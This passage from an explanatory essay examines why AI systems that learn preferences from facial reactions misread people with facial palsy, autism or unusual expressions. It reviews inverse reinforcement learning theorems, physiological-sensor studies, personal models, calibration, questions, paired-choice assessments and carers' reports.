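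Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such silly planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, some degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person has no preferences and the planner contains all the behavior. They also show that flipping both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. They argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. To find it, the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions and which it can't get from observation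 alone.

Much of this also applies to faces. If a rule that turns wants into expressions replaces the planner, the first proof still works, because some such rule could produce the same expression whatever the person wants. The degenerate explanation corresponds to a woman who wants nothing and has a still face, and the flipped explanation to the reversed smile. The first is uncomfortably close to what the robot concluded about the curtains.

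The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the theorem assumes that the learner has only the person's behavior to go on, whereas scientists know a good deal about faces from other sources. A surgeon doesn't need to know whether a patient likes daylight to establish that the patient's facial nerve doesn't work. This knowledge doesn't remove the need for assumptions, but it makes some of them much easier to defend than a general theory of human rationality.

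Hong and colleagues asked how wrong the inferred rewards can be when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. They first found that, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to push a lever, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the true model is extremely close to the assumed one. However, they constructed this case by altering the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the data, and they think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

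Their second answer is more hopeful. Under certain conditions, the error in the reward has a limit proportional to the error in the model:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed models

Here "divergence" is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and *c* depends on how sharply the probabilities of actions change with the reward. Hong and colleagues also tested this in simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, using a model of how ten real people played the game. As the assumed model got closer to the players' behavior, the inferred reward got steadily closer to the true reward.

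The same algebra should apply to reactions that meet the conditions, but it does little to help the woman with the still face, because her divergence isn't small. When she is pleased, her readings are 0.48 away from the designers' model of liking and 0.01 away from their model of indifference. The robot infers indifference because that model is over 40 times closer by this measure. The result does support building better models of individual people, since a smaller divergence gives a tighter limit.

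One of the conditions may also fail for faces. Roughly, it requires that once raising the reward has made an action less probable, raising it further doesn't make the action more probable again. Smiles may break this rule, since people smile when frustrated as well as when delighted. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the limit when its conditions don't hold could make the inference catastrophically bad without anyone knowing.

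Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies a common model in which people usually choose better actions and a "temperature" sets how consistently they do so. They prove that a learner using this model is guaranteed to rank all courses of action correctly if the temperature is the only thing wrong with the model, but that any other error removes the guarantee.

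The temperature is a bit like the multiplier *a*, since both set how strongly a preference shows. By analogy, a learner with unlimited data might still correctly rank the options of someone who is simply less expressive, as long as it compares that person's reactions with each other instead of judging whether each one looks like liking. But under the theorem, a set of rewards is equivalent to the same rewards multiplied by ten. This is fine for one person, but the theorem doesn't help when two housemates want different things, because the multiplier then determines whose preference wins.

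Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two sets of rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that, for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, arbitrarily small errors in the model can allow errors in the reward close to the maximum. It also criticizes Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two sets of rewards can be close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders.

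Their general framework covers anything that can be computed from a reward, so it could include facial reactions. Several of the specific results don't transfer so easily because they concern how much people discount future rewards, which matters for planning but has no obvious role in a smile at something that has just happened. The result about smooth models does seem to transfer. Suppose two people are almost indifferent to an option, one leaning slightly towards it and the other slightly against it. They have opposite preferences but behave almost identically, so a tiny error in the model could lead a learner to mistake one for the other.

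Someone with a still face may look almost the same whether they strongly like or strongly dislike something, so a reaction-based learner could get even their strongest preferences wrong. With typical people, its mistakes about faint preferences arguably matter little.

These theorems are about what a learner can guarantee, but in practice poor readings don't always ruin learning. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a system that learned partly from brain signals recorded from twelve people. Nearly everyone's signals helped it learn faster, even when the software decoded them only moderately well. But the system also received a reward from the task itself, which kept it working toward the right goal, whereas the robot with the curtains has only the woman's face to learn from.

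### Would a careful learner simply abstain?

One might object that these examples assume an overconfident robot. A well-designed learner would be calibrated, meaning that predictions it made with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time. Its confidence would be low for an unusual face, so it would leave the decision to the person.

The objection is partly right, because the calculations treat each morning's reading as independent evidence, which exaggerates the robot's confidence if the same face produces the same misreading every day. But correcting for this doesn't remove the error. If the robot counted 20 readings as five, it would still be about 86% sure that the muted woman was indifferent, and would still favor dislike over liking by about 56 to 1 for the woman with the lopsided smile.

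Calibration is also usually an average over many people. Suppose the robot is 98% sure that each of 1,000 users is indifferent to something, and it is right about 980 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, even if the 20 it is wrong about all have facial palsy.

The robot also might not detect anything unusual. Under the designers' model, an indifferent person should give about 3 positive, 14 neutral and 3 negative readings in 20. The muted woman gave 3, 15 and 2. Someone who dislikes an option should give about 2, 6 and 12, and the woman with the lopsided smile gave 3, 5 and 12. Both sets of readings look like those of ordinary people with different preferences, so a check for strange data would pass them.

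To abstain at the right time, the robot must start with a substantial probability that a face is hard to read. If it gives the muted woman's own reaction model a 1% chance of applying and the designers' model 99%, it is still about 98% sure after her 20 readings that she is indifferent. If her readings continued in the same proportions, it would take about 410 mornings for that probability to fall to 50%. If it had started with a 50% chance for each model, it would have ended up with 38% for liking, 36% for indifference and 26% for dislike, and it would have had good reason to ask.

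A learner that considers several reaction models is an improvement, but its caution depends heavily on the probability it initially assigns to unusual facial reactions. If the designers base that probability on how common these reactions are in the population, it will be low for everyone, including the people for whom it should be high. A woman with facial paralysis could correct it in a sentence by telling the robot that her face doesn't move much.

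Abstaining also has drawbacks. If the robot leaves the curtains shut because it is uncertain, the woman wakes in the dark, and the robot gets no new readings that could change its estimate of what she wants.

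## Bodily signals, personal models, questions and choices

If a robot can't tell from the woman's face what she wants, it could measure her pulse, or study her until it knows how she in particular reacts. It could also ask her whether she likes the daylight, or offer her a choice and see what she takes. Each of these methods could correct some of the errors calculated above, but none of them works for everyone.

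### Heart rate and a box of toys

Heart rate, sweating and skin temperature change with arousal (how activated the body is). If people with unusual expressions react inwardly much as others do, a wristband could detect a reaction that the camera records as neutral.

*Physiological and communicative emotional disconcordance in children on the autism spectrum* (Finkel, Sah and colleagues, 2024) compared arousal with outward expression in 41 autistic and 39 non-autistic children. About half were aged 2 to 4 and half 8 to 12. An experimenter gave each child a transparent container of attractive toys and left the room. The lid was too tight for the younger children to unscrew, and the older children had the wrong keys. Sensors recorded each child's heart rate, and coders who did not know which children were autistic rated the distress in each child's face, voice and body from 0 to 3.

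Heart rates rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that the autistic children would show less distress, but both groups showed about the same amount. Their main hypothesis was that arousal and expression would be less closely linked in autistic children. The table gives the correlations between peak heart rate and each kind of expression, adjusted for resting heart rate.

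| Group | Face | Voice | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic, aged 2–4 | 0.14 | 0.37 | -0.11 |
| Autistic, aged 2–4 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Non-autistic, aged 8–12 | 0.53 | -0.03 | 0.58 |
| Autistic, aged 8–12 | -0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Among the older children, a faster heart rate was associated with a more distressed face only in the non-autistic group, which fits the hypothesis. The younger groups looked similar, differing clearly only for the voice, and only when the researchers used average heart rate instead of the peak (0.48 against -0.30). However, another analysis, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, found links between heart rate and all three kinds of expression in the older autistic children. The researchers also expected alexithymia to explain any mismatch, but the links between the two disappeared after correction for the number of tests.

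Support for the hypothesis is therefore mixed, and Finkel and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed about 50 children per group. The correlations also show only whether the children with the fastest hearts looked the most upset, while a robot needs data on whether a particular child looks more upset when her own heart speeds up.

The evidence for similar heart rates is stronger. Zantinge, van Rijn and colleagues gave a locked box to 29 autistic and 45 non-autistic children aged 3 to 6 (*Physiological Arousal and Emotion Regulation Strategies in Young Children*, 2017). Heart rates rose during the task and fell afterwards in the same pattern in both groups. A pulse sensor might therefore reveal frustration in an autistic child whose face doesn't show it.

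### Why a pulse doesn't show what someone likes

Both experiments made children frustrated, so the researchers already knew that a faster heart rate was probably a bad sign. The robot with the curtains has no such context. The woman's pulse may rise because the daylight delights her or because the motor startled her.

Suppose her pulse jumps on 60% of mornings if she likes having the curtains opened, on 60% if she dislikes it and on 20% if she doesn't care. Over ten mornings, the robot records six jumps. To compare liking with indifference, it calculates:

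(0.60 / 0.20)⁶ × (0.40 / 0.80)⁴ ≈ 46

The readings favor liking and dislike each over indifference by 46 to 1. If the robot started with all three equally probable, it now gives liking and dislike just under 50% each. This corrects the mistake of thinking that she doesn't care, but the robot still can't tell whether to open the curtains.

Movement can also make sensor readings misleading. *From motion to emotion* describes models that used wearable devices to detect challenging behavior in autistic people. Models that used only movement did better than those that used skin conductance, skin temperature or all the signals together. The devices may have detected the behavior itself more than the feeling behind it. In the woman's case, getting out of bed would raise her pulse whatever she thought of the curtains.

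### Skin temperature in children with Moebius syndrome

Bodily signals might suit people with Moebius syndrome, whose faces can't show much. In 2019, two overlapping groups of researchers used a thermal camera, which measures skin temperature from a distance, to test children with the syndrome. Arousal changes blood flow to the skin, which shifts facial temperature by fractions of a degree.

Nicolini, Manini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy*, showed cartoon clips to nine children with Moebius syndrome and 15 without it. The characters were in happy, sad or frightening situations, and a neutral clip came before each emotional one. The researchers measured how much the tip of the nose warmed or cooled from the neutral clip to the emotional one. The average change did not differ significantly between the groups, but the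 average size of the change, regardless of direction, was smaller in the children with Moebius syndrome (0.15 degrees against 0.26).

Nicolini and colleagues conclude that an inability to move the face weakens the experience of emotion. That goes well beyond their data. Most of the children didn't answer when asked how the clips made them feel, so nobody knows whether they felt less. Nine children is also a very small sample.

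In *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* (2019), De Stefani, Ardizzi and colleagues showed 13 children with the syndrome and 16 without it faces that changed from neutral to happy, surprised, angry or disgusted. Compared with neutral faces, the emotional ones warmed the skin of the children without the syndrome by an average of 0.05 degrees and cooled that of the children with it by 0.08. The cooling was slightly larger than the warming, although the researchers describe the result as lower thermal variation. They also note that skin often cools when people are stressed or frustrated. The children with Moebius syndrome could therefore have reacted differently rather than less.

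Both studies suggest that skin temperature is a poor guide to valence. Temperature did not differ significantly between emotions in De Stefani and colleagues' study. In Nicolini and colleagues' study, sad clips warmed the nose more than the others did, but happy and frightening clips did not differ significantly in their effect. A robot that relied on the camera might not be able to distinguish a child who was enjoying a cartoon from one who was scared of it.

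### Comparing a person with herself

De Stefani and colleagues also measured how much each child's heart rate varied with breathing, which reflects the activity of a nerve that calms the heart. At rest, heart rate varied less with breathing in the children with Moebius syndrome. When the children watched the faces, the change in this variation from their own resting level did not differ significantly between the groups.

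Software that compared every child with a typical resting level might treat low variation as a sign of stress and conclude that a child with Moebius syndrome was stressed all day. Comparing the child with her own resting level would avoid this error and remove the constant *b* from the formula for observers' errors.

Using a baseline doesn't correct the multiplier *a*. If software ignored temperature changes below 0.2 degrees, it would detect the average reaction of Nicolini and colleagues' comparison group but miss that of the children with Moebius syndrome. The robot also has to choose the right baseline. Waking raises the woman's pulse, so her pulse on mornings when the curtains stay shut would be a better baseline than her pulse while she is asleep.

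Bodily sensors also have a representation problem. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, examined 26 datasets used to build emotion software, covering 1,121 people in total. Where a dataset's creators reported an average age, it was almost always between 20 and 30. The four datasets of purely physiological data contained between 15 and 40 people each. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga warn that combining different kinds of signal may amplify the gaps in each. Adding a wristband to a camera won't necessarily help someone missing from both sets of training data.

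### A robot that learned one child at a time

A personal model could correct both *b* and *a* by learning how one person reacts. Ognjen Rudovic and his colleagues built an early example for autism therapy, described in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (Rudovic, Lee and colleagues, 2018). They recorded 35 autistic children, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, aged 3 to 13. Each child spent about 25 minutes with a therapist and a small humanoid robot called NAO. They collected video, sound, heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature.

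Five trained coders watched the recordings and continuously rated each child's valence, arousal and engagement from -1 to +1. The researchers then trained one network on all the children. To personalize it, they adjusted copies of it in stages, first to the child's country, then to gender and finally to the individual child. The network also received an expert's ratings of each child's autistic traits.

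On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the personal version of the network averaged 0.59 with the coders' ratings, and the coders averaged 0.55 with one another. The network was compared with the average of five coders, which is steadier than any one coder's ratings, so its higher score doesn't mean that it read the children better than people did, as Rudovic and colleagues acknowledge.

Personalization helped most children but not all. The personal version estimated valence significantly better than the general one for 24 of the 35 children, arousal for 23 and engagement for 31, but all three for only 15. It did worse for some children, including the only two girls in the Japanese group. The network had so little data on girls in Japan that it learned accidental details of these two children's recordings. The same could happen with someone who has a rare way of expressing herself, since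 a system has few similar people to learn from and must rely on her own data.

The researchers recorded each child in only one session and split each recording at random into parts for training and testing. The results therefore don't show how well the network would have worked for the same child a week later. In 48% of the data, at least one channel was missing, for example because the child's face was out of view or the child refused the wristband. Children in Serbia moved more, which often disrupted the readings, and physiology alone was much less useful there than in Japan.

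But the biggest difficulty for a preference learner is that the labels came from coders, who rated how the children looked and sounded to them. A personal model trained on their ratings learns how strangers read a particular child, and strangers often misread autistic people. The model can match the coders' ratings more closely, but it can't correct their mistakes about the child. Training the coders might not help, since training made observers of people with Moebius syndrome kinder but no more accurate.

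Newer software can repeat the mistake with less human involvement. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025), which also uses NAO, combined several existing emotion programs to label its training data. It checked this method against a psychologist's labels on 61 images of autistic children, after removing some images that were difficult to label. The first images removed from such a test would probably be those of children whose expressions confuse psychologists, and these children most need the test to include them.

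### What recent personal models can and can't do

Personal models still tend to do better than general ones. In *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025), the best personal model was right 95.59% of the time and the best general one 69.92%. Gains like this may be overstated, because neighboring stretches of one recording resemble each other and a model can score well by recognizing the occasion instead of the emotion. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* also found that personalized models predicted people's emotions with less error, but warned that its results might reflect similar dependencies. In some tests, the most personal model did worse than predicting the average.

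The gain also varies between people. *CLIP-AUTT* (2026) adjusts a general model to the movements of each user's face. On videos of ten people under stress, it was right 80.8% of the time on average, more than six rival methods. For two of the ten it was right every time, but for one it was right only 54.6% of the time, and none of the rivals did better for that person. (Nearly all its scores are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably had only about 11 clips of each person, and a single clip could change a score by nine points.)

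*Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER* (2026) offers a good explanation for such differences. It used two collections of brain-wave recordings to predict valence and arousal, and found that training on a person's own recordings helped only where that person's signal changed with the emotion in a repeatable way. For valence in one collection, personal training raised the chance of ranking a positive trial above a negative one from 56% to 65%. It didn't reliably help with arousal in that collection or with either measure in the other.

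### Calibration on events with a known value

Calibration can distinguish the two women whose readings at the curtains were identical, because the robot already knows how good or bad the calibration events are for each of them.

Suppose the woman with the lopsided smile has chosen the same song every evening for years, and everyone knows she hates the vacuum cleaner. The robot counts the song as *f* = +1 and the vacuum cleaner as *f* = -1. It scores each positive reading as +1, each neutral one as 0 and each negative one as -1, then averages them. Leaving out the noise, it can calculate:

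a = (average reading for the song − average reading for the vacuum cleaner) / 2

If the song averages -0.5 and the vacuum cleaner +0.3, then *a* is -0.4 and *b* is -0.1. Because *a* is negative, her face reads in reverse. Her readings at the curtains averaged -0.45, so the robot had recorded that she hated daylight. The corrected estimate is (-0.45 + 0.1) / -0.4, or about +0.9, so she likes daylight almost as much as her song.

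It's more likely, though, that her readings are negative either way. If the song and the vacuum cleaner both average -0.45, then *a* is zero, and the robot would have to divide by zero to estimate what she thinks of the curtains. Calibration can't fix a channel that carries no information, but it can reveal the problem, so the robot can ignore her face and find out what she thinks in some other way.

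A face that carries only a little information is nearly as hard to learn from. For the woman with the muted face, the average readings for things she likes and things she dislikes differ by only 0.1. With ten liked and ten disliked events, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.22. The robot would need about 200 of each, more disliked events than most people would tolerate, for the true difference to be twice the typical chance difference.

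The known events must also be as good or bad for the person as everyone assumes. In *Defining and Measuring Indices of Happiness and Unhappiness in Children*, researchers looked for each autistic child's individually chosen signs of happiness in a condition expected to make him happy and one expected to make him unhappy. Jesse showed his signs in 23% of the observed intervals in the happy condition and 1% in the unhappy one. For Daniel, the figures were 30.4% and 41.4%. Daniel's signs may not have meant what the adults thought, or he may have preferred the condition they expected to make him unhappy. These figures alone can't show which.

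A calibration can go out of date. The facial movements of someone recovering from Bell's palsy may change every week, and surgery or an injection can change a smile much faster than the robot can relearn it.

### Letting people correct the software

A system could let people correct it as they go, instead of being calibrated once. *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking* (Ellenberg and Krug, 2025), a short workshop paper, proposes but doesn't test several ways to do this in virtual reality, where software reads a user's face and animates an avatar to match.

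They suggest that the software should show users how it interprets their emotions, so they can check whether it is right. It could calibrate at the start and then improve as users point out its mistakes. Users could also amplify a weak expression, or trigger an emotion by hand when the software can't recognize it.

These tools address different errors. Scaling would help the housemate with the still face, whose strong dislike of the music counted for only -0.3. If she multiplied her readings by nine, that would become -2.7 and outweigh the other housemate's +0.9. But scaling would also enlarge the camera's mistakes and the error from a reversed smile, and her housemate could scale up his own readings too.

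Users can correct the software when it misinterprets a reversed or late reaction, but only if they notice the mistake. The woman who lost her daylight after three mornings would see only closed curtains. It would help if the robot told her its conclusion ("you seem to dislike having the curtains open") as well as its reading of her smile, because she cares about the curtains and may not care whether the smile was read as contemptuous.

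A user who triggers an emotion by hand is reporting what she feels, and the software no longer reads her face. A robot could get the same information by asking her.

### Asking

If a woman with facial palsy answers "yes, I like it" and such answers are right 95% of the time, one answer favors liking over disliking by 19 to 1. The robot needed about 145 mornings to get equally strong evidence from her muted face, even with a perfect model of it. An answer can also separate the parts of an event, which a smile can't. If she says "I love the light but the motor is too loud," the robot can learn to keep opening the curtains but do it more quietly.

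People with alexithymia may give unreliable reports of their feelings. They could find "Shall I keep doing this?" easier to answer than "How did that make you feel?", because the first question doesn't require them to name a feeling. They still need to know what they want, which may be harder with something new.

People who speak little may use augmentative and alternative communication, which includes pointing at pictures, typing and apps that speak the words a user selects. *Aging Up AAC* (2024) examines such apps for autistic adults and cites research by Donaldson and colleagues on autistic adults who can speak but also use these methods. A robot should therefore offer these methods to everyone, including people it hears speaking. However, a person can't select "the motor is too loud" in an app if nobody has added the words.

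Simpler questions can also help. *The Relationship Between Personal Wellbeing, Choice and NDIS Individualised Planning and Support* used a questionnaire in which people with intellectual disabilities rate how happy they are with parts of their lives, using drawings of faces and a scale from 0 to 10. An earlier study found that 114 people with mild to moderate intellectual disability gave reasonably stable answers when they repeated the questionnaire. That result may not apply to people with severe disabilities, and satisfaction with one's health or safety is much broader than a preference about curtains.

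Some people also tend to say yes to whatever someone asks, a habit called acquiescence. They may want to please the questioner or may not have understood the question. Suppose someone says yes 95% of the time when she likes something and 80% of the time when she doesn't. She is only about 1.2 times as likely to say yes when she likes something as when she doesn't, but 4 times as likely to say no when she doesn't like it as when she does. A robot that knew this would take her rare refusals seriously and treat her agreement as weak evidence. It could also ask the opposite question. If she agrees both that the curtains should be open and that they should be shut, the robot has learned that she tends to say yes, but it still doesn't know which she prefers.

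### Choosing between two things

A choice between two options avoids this problem, because a person can't say yes to both. In *A comparison of two approaches for identifying reinforcers*, Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1992) developed a procedure that uses such choices for people with severe and profound disabilities. A reinforcer is something that makes a person more likely to repeat the behavior that led to it. An earlier procedure had offered people one item at a time and recorded whether they approached it. Fisher and colleagues put two items in front of the person, gave them the first one they approached and took the other away. They paired each of 16 items with every other, for a total of 120 pairs.

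The choices separated liked items from less-liked ones more clearly than the earlier procedure had, and better predicted which items people would work for. The earlier procedure produced false positives. People sometimes approached an item that turned out not to be a reinforcer, perhaps because they had nothing else to reach for.

Suppose a man who speaks little has a robot that can open the curtains, play music, turn on a lamp or run a fan. The robot first demonstrates each action alongside a matching picture card, and includes a blank card that means "do nothing". It then offers him two cards at a time and carries out the option he touches. The five options make ten pairs, and each option appears in four of them.

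| Option | Chosen instead of | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Daylight, lamp, nothing, fan | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Daylight | Lamp, nothing, fan | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Lamp | Nothing, fan | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Nothing | Fan | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Fan | None | 0 of 4 | 0% |

Without the blank card for "nothing", his choices would show that he prefers daylight to the fan but not whether he likes either of them. He chose the blank card over the fan and daylight over the blank card, so the robot can infer, without reading his face, that he probably likes the daylight and dislikes the fan.

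Ten choices are still weak evidence, because someone who touched cards at random would produce a perfectly consistent ranking like this one about 12% of the time. The robot should repeat all ten pairs with the cards on opposite sides. A random chooser would give the same consistent ranking twice only about once in 8,700 tries. Swapping sides also detects someone who always touches the left-hand card, because they would then choose every option exactly 50% of the time.

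Real people can be less consistent. *Shining a Light on the Challenging Behaviors of Adolescents with Comorbid Diagnoses* repeated a picture-based assessment three times with four adolescents. Danny's and Amy's rankings were similar each time, and John's were similar only in the last two sessions. Andrew's were never significantly related, which a single session would not have revealed. His preferences may have changed, or the pictures may not have meant much to him.

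### Who chooses the options

A preference assessment can't show that someone loves the sound of rain if nobody includes it. In *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, researchers found most of the candidate options by interviewing clinicians who knew the participant, then offered participants seven kinds of social interaction and a control option. This is sensible, but it means the person chooses from what other people think they might like.

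The adolescents' assessment included a partial remedy, a written card that said "Your Choice". It was the only item John strongly preferred, and one of Amy's four favorites. A robot could offer something similar if it then let the person lead it to whatever they wanted.

Choices also reveal the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. The table would look the same whether the man likes music slightly more than daylight or much more. In a shared home, the robot would again have no fair way to weigh his wishes against someone else's. Some important options, such as moving to a different house, also can't be offered on a card and carried out a minute later.

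People with profound physical and intellectual disabilities may be unable to choose in this way, because they can't reach for either item or can't connect a picture with what it stands for. A robot could accept a look instead of a touch, and could place the items one above the other for someone who can't move her eyes sideways.

### Carers as interpreters

When neither questions nor choices work, a parent or carer often has to say what the person wants. Carers can suggest options a robot would never try, but they can also be very confident when they are wrong.

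*Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* compared what four people said they liked, what their carers said and what they chose. The three sources mostly agreed, and carers named six of the seven activities that participants named. But when Dorothy could choose, a puzzle was among her favorites, although neither she nor her carers had said she especially liked puzzles. Luka's carers had suggested cards, which he didn't often choose. These people could still speak, so they had probably told their carers many of their preferences. Agreement might be lower for someone who has never been able to say what she likes.

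Feelings that don't show are harder to judge. Finkel and colleagues describe a study by Keith and colleagues in which autistic adolescents without intellectual disabilities reported anxiety that was related to their bodily arousal, while their parents' reports of that anxiety were not. A robot that relied on the parents' reports over the adolescents' would have used the worse source.

A carer's account is probably most useful as a list of things to test. If a mother thinks her son loves the fan, the robot can include the fan among his choices, and his repeated refusal should count for more than her opinion. *Self- and Caregiver-Reported Choice-Making in Autistic Adults* (Kim, Gillespie-Lynch and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that either the person or a caregiver can answer about how the person makes choices. Averaging the two accounts when they disagree would be a mistake, because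 a carer may find it convenient to believe that the person is happy with the present arrangements.

### Effort, privacy and pressure to smile

Most of these alternatives require more effort from the user than a reaction-based learner does. A question takes a few seconds, but a robot that asks about everything becomes a nuisance. Ten pairs of cards might take a few minutes, while 120 could take days. It seems reasonable to ask for this effort when the robot will repeat an action every day, or when it is about to stop an action because of how the user's face looked.

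Sensors require less effort from users but reveal more about them. A camera that detects reactions to the curtains has to be in the bedroom. Finkel and colleagues support using wearable sensors so that adults don't miss autistic children's stress. These sensors could help a child who can't show that she is upset, but they could also reveal a feeling she was trying to keep to herself. Ellenberg and Krug argue that users should control which data a system uses and be able to turn recognition off. Users only have a real choice if the robot still works properly without the data, for instance by accepting a spoken request or a switch beside the bed. Even a statement that helps the robot understand a user, such as "my face doesn't move much", is medical information, and the robot doesn't need to send it to the manufacturer.

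The harm is hardest to see when people adapt to the machine. If the curtains open only when the software detects a smile, an autistic woman has a reason to practice smiling, much as visitors to the Amsterdam museum exaggerated their expressions for a video game character. The curtains would open and the designers would see their accuracy improve, but she would have to perform every morning, and such camouflaging can be exhausting. Ellenberg and Krug argue that systems should adapt to how people express themselves, since there is no correct way to do it. Their proposal to show users the software's reading could work against this, because a woman who sees "neutral" on a screen may try to fix her face. A button beside the reading labeled "wrong, I like this" would be an easier way for her to respond.
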